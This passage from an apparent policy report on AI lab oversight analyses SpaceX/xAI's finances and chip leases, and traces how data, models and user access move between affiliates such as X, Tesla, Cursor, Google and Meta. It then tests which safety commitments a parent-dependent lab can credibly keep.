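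American accounting rules reach that result in stages. The first step is to determine who controlled the equipment before the lease began. If xAI had bought the chips, or had gained control of them before they passed to Valor, xAI counts as the seller even if the chips went straight from the manufacturer to its data centre. The next step is to determine whether Valor gained control of them. It did not if the lease back to xAI covers most of the equipment's remaining life, or if the rent is worth nearly as much as the equipment itself. Valor also did not gain control if xAI can buy the equipment back, unless the price would be the market value at the time of purchase and similar equipment is readily available elsewhere.

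If Valor did not gain control of the chips, xAI has not made a sale. It keeps them among its assets and depreciates them each year. It records the cash from Valor as a debt and divides each "rent" payment between interest and principal.

In the related-party section of its prospectus, SpaceX describes the leases but does not identify which condition the transactions failed. The length of the lease is a plausible candidate, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years and a lease long enough to repay the investor may cover most of their useful life. Fortune has inferred that SpaceX's auditor refused to accept any other treatment, but the rules could produce the same result without any dispute between the company and its auditor.

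For example, a lab might receive $100 million for its chips and agree to pay $25 million a year for five years. If this were a true sale with an ordinary operating lease, the lab would report $25 million of rent as an operating cost each year. As a loan, the deal carries interest of about 8%, so roughly $8 million of the first year's payment is interest and $17 million is repayment, which leaves a debt of $83 million. The lab also reports $20 million of depreciation that year, assuming the chips last five years.

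The difference affects how an overseer should read the AI segment's results. Operating income is profit before interest and tax, so it leaves out the interest on any Valor lease that SpaceX treats as a loan. Adjusted EBITDA, another measure SpaceX publishes, starts from operating income and adds back depreciation on the chips, share-based pay and some one-off charges, so it leaves out almost the whole cost of equipment financed this way. In the second quarter of 2026, the AI segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but a positive adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

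Treating leases as loans also raises reported debt. Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus*, relaying a report by The Information, put SpaceX's debt at about $23 billion at the end of 2025, up from $14 billion a year earlier, and linked the rise to a $4.5 billion lease deal with Valor. If SpaceX counted that whole amount as debt, the deal would account for half of the increase. Gerut cites an analyst's projection for 2025 that is much higher, at $50.7 billion. Before using any total for SpaceX's debt, an overseer should check its date and which leases it includes.

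### Who pays for the AI segment

The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls Starlink "the cash machine funding everything else". Segment figures can be used to test that claim. The table below uses 2025 figures from the investor Tunguz and from an information leaflet on the share offering by SpaceX (2026). The AI segment's adjusted EBITDA is the group total of $6.6 billion minus the adjusted EBITDA of the other two segments. The last row subtracts capital spending from adjusted EBITDA to show roughly how much cash each business had left or needed.

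| 2025, $ billion | Starlink's segment | Rockets | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Operating income | 4.4 | −0.7 | −6.4 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 7.2 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| Capital spending | 4.2 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| Cash left or needed | 3.0 | −3.1 | −14.0 |

Starlink had about $3 billion left after its own capital spending, and the rocket business needed slightly more than that. Other sources therefore had to cover nearly all of the $14 billion that the AI segment needed. This was partly because xAI was still a separate company in 2025 and raised its own money. It appears beside Starlink in the table only because SpaceX restated its accounts. The calculation is also rough, because it leaves out tax, interest and the timing of customers' payments, and some of the capital spending may overlap with equipment that Valor financed.

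Since the merger, SpaceX has been able to move Starlink's profits to the AI business without anyone else's agreement, but the AI business has needed far more than those profits. In the second quarter of 2026, Starlink's segment earned $1.7 billion of operating income, The Next Web reported, while the AI segment spent $15.8 billion on capital equipment. By the same rough measure, the AI segment needed $14.7 billion that quarter, more than in all of 2025.

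Outside investors made up the difference. The public offering raised about $85.7 billion after costs, and SpaceX then borrowed $25 billion in bonds, according to Tunguz. Together, the two sums would pay for about seven quarters of AI capital spending at the second-quarter rate. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told investors to expect similar capital spending in each of the next two quarters, Fortune (2026) reported. Capital spending for the whole group came to $19.6 billion in the third quarter. At the end of September, SpaceX held $51.3 billion in cash and equivalents, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025.

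Once money from investors and Starlink's customers is in the same account, nobody can trace the funding for a particular chip to either source, but an overseer can compare how much came from each. On these figures, Starlink's profits helped, but the AI programme depended mainly on SpaceX's ability to raise money from investors. A fall in investor confidence would therefore threaten the programme sooner than a bad year for Starlink.

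The AI segment's own income became more important in the third quarter. Its revenue rose to $7.56 billion, Gerut reported, and the group made an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Starlink's segment contributed $2.37 billion of that profit, so rockets and AI together earned about $0.4 billion. The rocket business appears to have lost nearly $0.6 billion in the previous quarter. If it lost as much again, the AI segment earned about $1 billion, a sharp change from its second-quarter loss but still only a small fraction of the group's capital spending. Part of the AI segment's revenue growth came from SpaceX's purchase of Cursor rather than from demand for Grok or compute.

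### An outside price for SpaceX's compute

Compute that a group supplies to its own lab usually has no market price, but SpaceX's does because Anthropic rents some of it. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs through May 2029. Cape Fear Advisors' later estimate of $3.1 billion a month is for all the capacity SpaceX has agreed to deliver. That would be $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the AI segment's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so SpaceX can't have been delivering all of it by then.

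Neither company controls the other, so the price is much better evidence of the compute's value than any charge between SpaceX and its own subsidiary would be.

SpaceX's accounts allow a partial check on the size of the contract. An unnamed "Customer B", which The Next Web takes to be Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) gives total revenue as $7.8 billion, which puts Customer B's share at about $1.5 billion. SiliconANGLE reported that new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the same quarter. Customer B therefore seems to account for nearly all of that income, which supports the view that it is Anthropic. The rest of the AI segment, including X's advertising and Grok subscriptions, earned slightly less than $1 billion.

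The contract is less firm than its three-year length suggests. Three years at $15 billion a year would total $45 billion, but SpaceX (2026) reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from all the cloud agreements it closed in the quarter. Most of the difference is probably because either side can cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027, and accounting rules generally exclude revenue that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. An overseer should use the smaller figure when estimating how much of SpaceX's equipment spending its outside customers have committed to cover.

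The overseer can use the outside price to estimate the value of Grok's unbilled compute. It divides the customer's monthly payment by the capacity the customer rents, then multiplies by the capacity the lab uses. If a customer paid $100 million a month for 100 megawatts of data centre capacity and the lab used 200 megawatts of similar equipment, the group would be giving the lab about $200 million of compute a month.

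The estimate becomes less reliable the more the two arrangements differ. Newer chips do more work per megawatt, and a customer that can cancel may pay more than one that commits for years. Morningstar interprets Anthropic's contract as a way for SpaceX to earn money from idle capacity, and a seller may accept a low price for equipment it would otherwise leave unused. But a lab short of compute may pay a high price. A range is therefore more appropriate than a single figure. It should be reported separately from what the compute costs SpaceX to provide, because a group can support its lab by forgoing rent without spending additional cash.

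Anthropic's contract also shows that if SpaceX stopped running a Grok model, it could rent the chips to someone else, as long as demand lasted and the equipment suited the customer. SpaceX would still owe Valor the lease payments, but the rent could cover some of them.

### DeepMind's accounts and Meta's totals

DeepMind Technologies Limited's separate accounts show some of the dealings within the group that Alphabet's consolidated accounts leave out. In 2019 DeepMind had revenue of about £266 million and lost about £477 million. In 2020 its revenue rose to £826 million, and it made a profit of about £44 million. It became profitable because other parts of Alphabet paid it much more, not because it had found a new market for its research.

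The 2019 accounts also recorded a larger form of support: an Alphabet company waived about £1.1 billion of loans and interest that DeepMind owed it. The loans had let DeepMind spend far more than it earned. The waiver did not count towards that year's profit, since DeepMind still reported a loss, so an overseer who looked only at revenue and profit would have missed the largest transfer of the year.

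These figures are too old to describe DeepMind's present finances, but they show what to look for in the latest accounts, for 2025. Revenue shows how much other group companies paid DeepMind. The balance sheet has to list debts to group companies separately from other debts. A sudden fall in debts to group companies could mean repayment, a waiver or a conversion into shares, and the notes on equity should help show which happened. The overseer should then compare staff costs with revenue, because payments that always cover costs plus a small margin suggest the group sets DeepMind's income by formula.

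Even these accounts have gaps. British accounting standards allow a wholly owned subsidiary to leave out details of its dealings with other wholly owned members of the group, so a reader may see a total without learning who paid it or for what. The accounts also won't show any compute Google supplies without charge, or most of the lab's American operations. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", combined with other corporate costs in a single line.

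Outsiders have only group totals from which to estimate Meta's spending on its AI lab. The company spent about $72 billion on capital equipment in 2025, but it also uses its data centres to choose advertisements, rank posts and store photographs. The total is therefore a very loose upper limit on the equipment Meta bought for the lab that year. Comparing several years can narrow the range if the company explains what caused an increase, but it still won't give a figure for the lab alone.

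More information becomes available when Meta brings in outside money. In October 2025 it agreed to develop a large data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80%. Meta will rent the site from the venture and has promised to cover part of any shortfall in the site's value if Meta leaves. An overseer can trace the rent and the promise, as with Valor's leases to xAI, but would still have to ask Meta for its usage logs to find out how much of the site's compute goes to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

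## Tracing data, models and access to users between affiliates

When xAI buys a battery from Tesla, xAI records a cost and Tesla records revenue, so an overseer can compare the two figures. But X does not have to bill xAI for training a model on X users' posts, and X still has the posts afterwards. Several companies can use one copy of a dataset or a model at once without any of them recording a loss.

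An overseer needs to trace transfers of data, models and access to users between affiliates, because a lab can't reliably withdraw a model if it doesn't know who has a copy. Most of the evidence is in records that companies keep for other reasons.

| Record | What it can reveal | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policies, including old versions | When a company first allowed itself to share data or train on it | Anyone |
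| Data-protection files | Which company decides how to use the data, on what legal basis, and who receives it | Data-protection regulators |
| Licence agreements | Who may use a dataset or model, for what purpose and for how long | The parties, unless one of them has to publish it |
| Default settings | Whether users had to act to keep their data out | Anyone, if somebody saved a copy at the time |
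| App integrations | Which products use the lab's model, and whose servers run it | Partly public; the companies hold the technical details |
| Logs of access to model weights | Who holds a copy of the model or could make one | The lab |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without the lab's help, so records of who holds the weights are more important for safety than records of data or user access. They are also the hardest to obtain.

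Data-protection files have an advantage over accounts because data-protection law has no equivalent of consolidation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each company in a group needs its own legal basis for using personal data. The duty to record who received the data remains even when a merger removes a payment from the published accounts.

### How X posts came to train Grok

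In September 2023, X changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI models on the information it collected. Two months later, xAI launched Grok and advertised the chatbot's live access to X. X and xAI were separate companies at the time. Musk wrote that investors in X would own 25% of xAI. The stake could have been payment for data and access to users, but he did not say what it was for.

In July 2024 users noticed that X had switched on a setting for everyone that let it use their public posts and Grok conversations for training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU because X's European company is in Dublin, asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order in August. The court heard that X had begun using Europeans' posts on 7 May but had started to offer an opt-out only on 16 July. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between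 7 May and 1 August. In September it made that undertaking permanent, and the commission ended the case.

The undertaking cut off a supply of data but could not remove what a model had already learned, because training spreads each post's influence across the weights and leaves no single entry to delete. The commission then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, how the law applies to AI models. In December 2024 the board advised that a company deploying a model trained by another company should check whether the training was lawful. Affiliates that use Grok therefore can't assume that any fault in its training data is only xAI's problem.

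On 11 April 2025, two weeks after xAI acquired X, the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X's European company had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. That inquiry was still open in February 2026, when the commission began a second one into sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that New Mexico has since sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over the same issue. An overseer should check the current status of either inquiry with the commission before relying on it.

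Outsiders can't buy the access to X's posts that xAI receives, because in June 2025 X changed its terms to forbid software developers from training large AI models on them. SpaceX disclosed that Valor paid X about $1 million a year in 2024 and 2025 for services connected with X's API, which outside software uses to retrieve posts. Those payments are a poor guide to the value of xAI's access, because Valor is a related party and the service probably gave it much narrower rights. Reddit's data licences are a better comparison. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, or about $70 million to $100 million a year for a large archive of public conversation.

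Data can also move before two companies become affiliates. *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (IANS, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Musk announced that xAI had trained a new model, Grok 4.5, partly on data from the coding assistant Cursor. In July the two businesses were preparing to launch a jointly developed model, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX did not complete its purchase of Cursor until about 15 August, according to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). An overseer who started with the acquisition would miss the earlier data transfer. To trace it, the overseer would need to request the earlier agreement between the two companies and the settings under which Cursor's customers had allowed training on their code.

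### Combining data inside one company

At Meta and Google, data often passes between services that belong to the same company, so there may be no transfer between companies to trace. Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with this by regulating how data moves between services. It applies to "gatekeepers", the large platform companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Alphabet, Meta and ByteDance are gatekeepers.

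The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to get a user's consent before combining personal data from a designated service, such as Instagram or YouTube, with data from its other services. The gatekeeper also needs consent to use that data in another service that it provides separately, or to sign users in to a second service in order to combine their data. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper must wait a year before asking again for the same purpose. The exceptions are narrow and exclude "legitimate interests", the GDPR basis on which Meta relies when it trains on public posts. The DMA treats a whole corporate group as one undertaking, so moving a service into another subsidiary does not avoid the rule.

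It is less clear whether the rule covers AI training. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In the court's preliminary view, "combining" means linking data about the same person from two services, and putting posts from both into one training set doesn't do that. The court ruled in urgent proceedings in one country, and the Commission could disagree. Meta may also find it harder to escape the separate ban on using one service's data in another, because its chatbot, Meta AI, is arguably a different service from Instagram.

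Article 5(2) doesn't restrict the flow of posts from X to Grok, because the Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate X as a gatekeeper. It found that X was not an important gateway for businesses to reach consumers. X now belongs to a much larger group, but that finding was about X's role in the market, so the change of owner does not by itself undo it.

Whether Google can train AI on a publisher's web pages may depend on how the AI will be used. Publishers can tell Google not to train its AI models on their pages. But in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's search monopoly case that this opt-out did not bind Google's search division, which could still train AI features for search on the same pages. An overseer who recorded only that publishers had opted out of AI training at Google would miss the training that search could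 still do.

### Placing a chatbot in an affiliate's product

A lab also gains when an affiliate puts its chatbot in front of people who already use another product. The table compares four placements.

| Placement | Common controller | How users meet it | Payment visible to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in X | SpaceX, and Musk before the mergers | Built into the social network | None |
| Grok in Tesla cars | Musk, if he controls Tesla | Built into some cars; the driver starts it | Small payments from Tesla to xAI for undisclosed purposes |
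| Gemini in Google's products | Alphabet | Built into search, Android, email and other products | None |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Meta | A button in the app | None |

Grok's placement in Tesla cars is the easiest to trace because it involves two separate listed companies. Tesla began adding Grok to cars in July 2025 and told drivers that xAI would process their conversations. Since Grok's answers come from xAI's servers, xAI could cut off a dangerous model without updating the cars, and Tesla could separately remove the feature through a software update. On X, SpaceX's management now controls both the model and the app, so no independent company could remove Grok if SpaceX chose to keep it running.

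Meta's placement of its chatbot in WhatsApp has drawn the most attention from competition authorities. Meta added the chatbot in Europe in March 2025, without an option to remove its button. Italy's competition authority opened a case that July to examine whether Meta was using its dominance in messaging to win users for its AI. In October Meta changed its business terms to require rival general-purpose chatbots to leave WhatsApp by 15 January 2026. The Italian authority extended its case and in December ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy.

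The European Commission opened its own case that December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order the company to restore rivals' access during the investigation. Meta responded in March by offering to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. The Commission had not reached a final decision by then. Brazil's competition authority has also opened a case over the same terms. An overseer should check each authority's latest decision, because temporary orders and offers like these can change at short notice.

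These competition cases are also useful for safety oversight because they establish when Meta added the chatbot to WhatsApp, whether users could refuse it and which company wrote the terms. Access to users can produce more data too. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see, though it excluded the EU and the UK at launch. WhatsApp therefore supplies the chatbot with users, whose conversations help Meta's advertising business.

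### Putting a price on free placement

As with compute, a price agreed between unconnected companies is the best guide to what placement is worth. In April 2025 Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, testified in the search case that Google had started paying Samsung in January to install Gemini on its phones, under a contract lasting at least two years. Google pays a fixed monthly amount for each device, plus a share of the revenue from advertising in the Gemini app. The amounts are not public, though a government lawyer described the fixed payment as an "enormous sum".

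Even without the figures, the contract's payment structure offers a way to estimate the value of a placement provided by an affiliate. Suppose a lab pays an unconnected phone maker 50 cents per device per month, plus 10% of the revenue from the placement. If an affiliate gives the lab a similar placement in front of 100 million users, the per-device fee would be worth $50 million a month. If those users generate $20 million of revenue a month, the revenue share would add $2 million. The affiliate's placement is therefore worth about $52 million a month to the lab, less anything the lab gives in return.

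A proposed deal with Telegram is a more direct comparison for Grok. In May 2025 Pavel Durov, who runs Telegram, announced that xAI would pay the messaging service $300 million in cash and shares to offer Grok to its more than one billion users for a year. Telegram would also keep half the revenue from subscriptions sold through its app. Musk replied that nobody had signed a deal, so the figure only indicates what xAI was prepared to discuss. The payment would be a little under 30 cents per user per year. If X has 500 million users, similar access there would be worth around $150 million a year, before any share of subscriptions. It might be worth more, because Grok is more prominent on X and can answer questions about posts as people read them.

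The fee that Meta charges rival chatbots on WhatsApp is a worse guide to what Meta AI's placement is worth. In Italy, Meta set the fee at about six euro cents per reply. A person who received ten replies a day would cost the rival €18 a month, close to the usual price of a paid chatbot subscription. Meta has an interest in setting a fee that keeps rivals out, and it is under investigation for that reason, so the fee probably overstates the placement's value.

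Payment can also run in the opposite direction. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model to run its assistant, Siri. Google pays Samsung to reach Samsung's users, whereas Apple would pay to use Google's model. An overseer valuing a placement should therefore ask which side would have paid if the two were unrelated companies.

It is unclear whether Tesla pays xAI for Grok in its cars or xAI pays Tesla to put it there. Tesla paid xAI $2 million in 2025 and $1 million in the first four months of 2026 under agreements whose purpose SpaceX did not specify. If those payments were for Grok, Tesla is a customer, as Apple would be. xAI's much larger purchases from Tesla could also include a placement fee. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla sold xAI $430 million of Megapacks and related systems in 2025, when xAI's purchases from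 Tesla totaled $506 million. If both companies recorded the batteries in the same year, at most about $76 million was left for everything else, including any placement fee, which may well have been zero.

### Macrohard and shared models

An affiliate that receives a model may be able to copy or change it. In June 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX and Tesla were privately testing Grok 4.5, which had not yet been released to the public. It is unclear from IANS's report of the announcement whether Tesla received a copy of the weights or only used the model through xAI's servers. If Tesla only used the servers, xAI could cut off its access in minutes. If Tesla had a copy, xAI would need Tesla's cooperation and both companies' logs to be sure that the model was no longer running. Whether giving an unreleased model to an affiliate counts as deploying it is a separate legal question.

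Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that can do office work by operating a computer, combines technology from xAI and Tesla. It began inside xAI, which applied to trademark the name in August 2025. When Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest in xAI, the two companies also signed a framework agreement for working together, according to Fortune (2026). In March, Musk presented Macrohard as a joint project and part of that investment deal.

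According to Firstpost, the system has two main parts: Grok, which works out what to do, and an agent developed by Tesla, which watches the screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. The system was to run on Tesla's own chip together with xAI's servers, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The enthusiast site Teslarati also reported a plan to let parked Teslas do office work, with a first release around September 2026.

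Two months after Musk's announcement, SpaceX told investors in its May 2026 prospectus that it and Tesla had not finalised "financial terms, intellectual property rights, and the ultimate term of our collaboration", as quoted in Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*. It gave the same warning about Terafab, their planned chip factory, and said both projects were at a very early stage.

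The terms still appear unsettled. SpaceX repeated the warning in its June prospectus, and in October EconoTimes still relied on it for the project's status. The technical work has continued. On 2 December the Korean journalist 함 (2026) reported in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* that Musk had demonstrated "Groktimus", an agent that combines Grok with Tesla's vision technology and plays a video game by watching the screen. Its design closely resembles Musk's description of Macrohard. Five days later the merger talks ended. GeekRadar's *Tesla and SpaceX end merger talks after failing to agree on price* (2026) covers both companies' notices and mentions no agreement about Macrohard in either. The companies may have signed one privately.

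Because Tesla and xAI are staying separate, someone may eventually have to divide ownership of Macrohard between them, which a merger would have made an internal matter. Suppose Tesla trains its agent on thousands of hours of Grok's instructions, and xAI improves Grok using recordings of the agent's mistakes. Each company then holds a model that depends on the other's work. In a dispute, xAI may want Tesla to stop using the agent because it learned from Grok, and Tesla can reply that the companies never agreed who owned it.

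Affiliates can just as easily leave safety duties unassigned. xAI might test Grok as a chatbot and Tesla might test its agent on simple tasks, while neither tests how the two behave together with access to a company's payroll. If copies of the agent run in customers' cars, Tesla would be the company able to update their software, but xAI might be the first to learn of a fault in Grok.

Before exchanging code, data or weights, the two companies could agree who tests the combined system, who must report an incident and who can order a shutdown, even if they haven't agreed a price. They can reasonably leave commercial terms open at an early stage, when neither side knows what the project will be worth, but that reason doesn't apply to safety terms. Waiting makes safety terms harder to negotiate, because by then each company has built products on the other's work and has more to lose from a shutdown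 clause.

### The transfer register

An overseer should ask the lab to keep a single register of the data, models and access to users that pass between affiliates, with an entry for each transfer. Each entry should state at least what moved, from whom to whom, for what use, and who can withdraw it. The description of what moved should say whether the recipient got a copy or only access, since that determines what withdrawal involves.

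DeepMind's work with British hospitals shows why the last item belongs in the register. DeepMind had promised that patient data from its Streams app, which alerts doctors to kidney problems, would never be connected to Google accounts or products. In 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the team behind the app. The hospitals still controlled the data under their contracts, so Google needed new agreements with them. Most signed in 2019, but Yeovil District Hospital declined, as its contract still entitled it to do after the reorganisation.

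The entries below use what is public about transfers to and from xAI.

| What moved | From and to | Use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts, as data for training | X to xAI | Training Grok | Users can opt out and regulators can restrict use; neither removes what a model has learned |
| Coding data | Cursor to xAI | Further training of Grok 4.5 | Unknown; depends on the original agreement and customers' settings |
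| Grok 4.5 before release; copy or access unknown | xAI to Tesla | Private testing | xAI alone if it gave access only; otherwise it needs Tesla's help |
| Grok, through xAI's servers | xAI to Tesla drivers | Assistant in cars | Either xAI or Tesla |
| Access to X's users | X to xAI | Distribution of Grok | SpaceX's management |
| Grok and Tesla's agent | Between xAI and Tesla | Macrohard | Not settled in any published agreement |

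The lab should update an entry whenever the use changes, even if nothing new is transferred, because a dataset supplied for testing can later be used for training. If the information for the last column is unknown or unsettled, the overseer should ask for a written answer before the lab shares the next version of the model.

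## Testing which safety commitments a dependent lab can keep

In its frontier AI framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI LLC promises to develop, release or use a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable (xAI, 2026). The framework does not mention SpaceX, although SpaceX's management could overrule xAI's safety staff.

An overseer can test a commitment like this one with four questions:

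1. Who has the authority to carry it out, and who could overrule them?
2. Can anyone withdraw the money, compute or staff it requires?
3. Would the lab or its parent gain by breaking it?
4. Would outsiders notice a breach?

A lab needs both authority and resources to keep a safety commitment. Whether it is likely to keep one also depends on the gain from breaking it and the chance of discovery. One favorable factor doesn't make up for an unfavorable one. For example, a lab with a generous safety budget can't hold back a model if its parent decides what to release.

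### Authority and resources

An overseer can start working out who controls a lab's releases by looking at job titles. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice-president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed the appointment, and a source quoted in Euronext's *Google shakes AI leadership, DeepMind chief shifts role* expected the change to steer Gemini towards products. That doesn't mean DeepMind will test its models less carefully, but an overseer should now ask whether Kavukcuoglu can delay a release without Pichai's approval, and whether Pichai can order one against the safety team's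 advice.

A promise to test models depends on having people who can do it, as well as money. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI who led its research and safety work, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, eight days after SpaceX bought the company. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another co-founder and at least six other researchers had also left within a few weeks. The timing doesn't prove that the merger caused the departures.

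In a corporate group, headquarters decides how much money each business gets, an arrangement economists call an internal capital market. Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) explains the advantages. Headquarters can know more about its divisions than a bank does, and it can move cash from one division to another with better prospects. Safety research can benefit, because it earns no revenue and no bank would lend against it. But headquarters can also take the money back when another project looks more attractive.

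In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), David Scharfstein and Stein described how this process can go wrong. In their model, managers of weak divisions lose less when they neglect their work to strengthen their bargaining position. The chief executive placates them with larger investment budgets, because he gives up less that way than by paying them cash. As a result, weak divisions get too much capital and strong ones too little.

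Applied to SpaceX, the model would suggest that the AI business may get too much money and Starlink too little. It does not predict that a safety team will be underfunded, and neither paper covers AI labs. But if budgets depend partly on bargaining strength, an overseer should find out who argues for the safety team when executives set its budget.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified a related problem in state-owned firms under socialism, which he called the "soft budget constraint". These firms expected the state to cover their losses, so losses did little to change their behaviour. Private groups can create the same expectation. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) presents SpaceX's purchase of xAI as a rescue of a company with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue. Alphabet's waiver of DeepMind's £1.1 billion debt in 2019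 is another example.

A lab that expects its parent to rescue it can afford to delay a release, but it also has less to lose from an accident. Which effect is stronger depends on the parent's conditions. The lab is still under pressure to release early if the parent's money depends on revenue targets or launch dates, but much of that pressure disappears if the parent sets aside money that the lab can spend only on testing.

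### When penalties deter a breach

Penalties deter a breach when the chance of detection times the resulting loss exceeds the gain:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance that someone detects the breach and acts on it. L is everything the lab would then lose, including fines, damages and customers. G is what the lab gains by breaking its promise, such as revenue from an earlier launch.

Suppose a lab would gain $100 million by skipping a month of tests, but would then face a 30% chance that the model causes harm and the lab owes $1 billion in damages. The expected loss is $300 million, so the lab has good reason to run the tests. But if the company that owes the damages has only $200 million in assets, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss falls to $60 million, and skipping the tests becomes profitable.

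Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because other people will bear the rest. In the formula, L becomes the smaller of the loss and the party's assets. Limited liability can put a lab in this position even when its parent is rich, because the parent usually risks only what it has invested in the lab.

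A soft budget constraint can have the same effect on a lab's managers as limited liability. If they expect the parent to pay $800 million of the $1 billion, they also act as though the loss were $200 million. But the parent then bears most of the loss, so it has a strong reason to make the lab run the tests. Under limited liability, the victims bear the uncovered loss, and they have no say in how the lab operates.

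State fines are too small for this limit to matter at xAI, but it could matter after a disaster. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's accounts show $9 billion of debt to Valor under the chip leases made through CTC, an xAI subsidiary, and that the chips in effect serve as collateral. Valor might therefore have a claim on some of the most valuable equipment ahead of people who could sue only the xAI companies.

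The calculation should also cover the people who make the decision, because their gains and losses can differ from the company's. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk one billion restricted shares. According to SpaceX, the shares vest in stages as its market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, provided it also establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. Another 302 million shares depend on market value and on data centres beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year, and neither award has a safety condition.

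These goals are so distant that a pause of a few months would probably make little difference to the awards. Musk's existing shares give him a more immediate interest. He had about 4.8 billion shares at the time of the offering, excluding restricted shares and options, so a 1% fall from the $135 offering price would have cost him about $6.4 billion. A decision's effect on the share price could therefore matter far more to him than any fine. This could discourage either a pause or a reckless release, depending on which investors feared more.

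The chance of detection depends heavily on employees, since outsiders rarely see internal tests. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leadership on safety problems. If the allegation is true, colleagues who knew about it would have had reason to keep quiet, which would have lowered the chance of detection.

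### Five common promises

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. It found that these policies cover testing, accountability, information security and safeguards on release. The table applies the four questions to five promises by a wholly owned lab that uses its parent's chips.

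| Promise | Authority | Resources someone could withdraw | Gain from a breach | Would outsiders notice? | Parent's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training | The parent, if it controls the chips and budget | Money for rent and wages during the pause | An earlier model | Rarely, without data centre logs | Needed |
| Reserve compute for safety | Whoever allocates the chips | The chips themselves | More chips for products or paying customers | No, without usage logs | Needed |
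| Test before release | The lab, unless the parent sets launch dates | Testers, and time with the finished model | Earlier revenue | They can see a late report, but not a weak test | Needed if the parent sets launch dates |
| Protect model weights | The lab and every affiliate that has a copy or runs the servers | Security staff and equipment | Lower costs and easier sharing | Often only after a leak | Needed, along with those of affiliates that have access |
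| Admit outside evaluators | The lab, for its own models | Access to the model and staff to assist | No delay and no embarrassing findings | Yes, if evaluators can disclose a refusal | Needed only for systems the parent or an affiliate runs |

A parent's signature means its own written promise to supply what the commitment requires and not to overrule it. The guarantee of the Valor leases is similar because it covers the lessee's other obligations as well as the payments. For a promise to pause, the parent would need to specify how long it will keep paying the lab's costs and who can end the pause.

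The wording of a promise can show that it isn't a commitment, in which case the four questions don't arise. xAI says it "will only proceed" with a model if it finds the risks acceptable, which amounts to a promise to stop otherwise. But if a running system would make harm materially more likely, xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" that system. This wording permits a shutdown without requiring one, so an overseer shouldn't record it as a commitment to shut down a dangerous model.

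### What a pause would cost xAI

In early 2026, the Valor leases cost about $479 million a month, or about $666,000 an hour. Under the law set out by the New York State Senate, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation, equal to about an hour and a half of lease payments. At that rate, xAI would owe Valor about $1.44 billion over a three-month pause.

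xAI would owe $1.44 billion in rent during a pause, but it would owe the same amount if it kept training. Comparing that sum with the $1 million cost of a breach therefore doesn't show that xAI would never pause. The rent does affect whether xAI can afford a pause, which depends on SpaceX. Three months of lease payments would have taken less than 3% of the cash SpaceX held at the end of September 2026.

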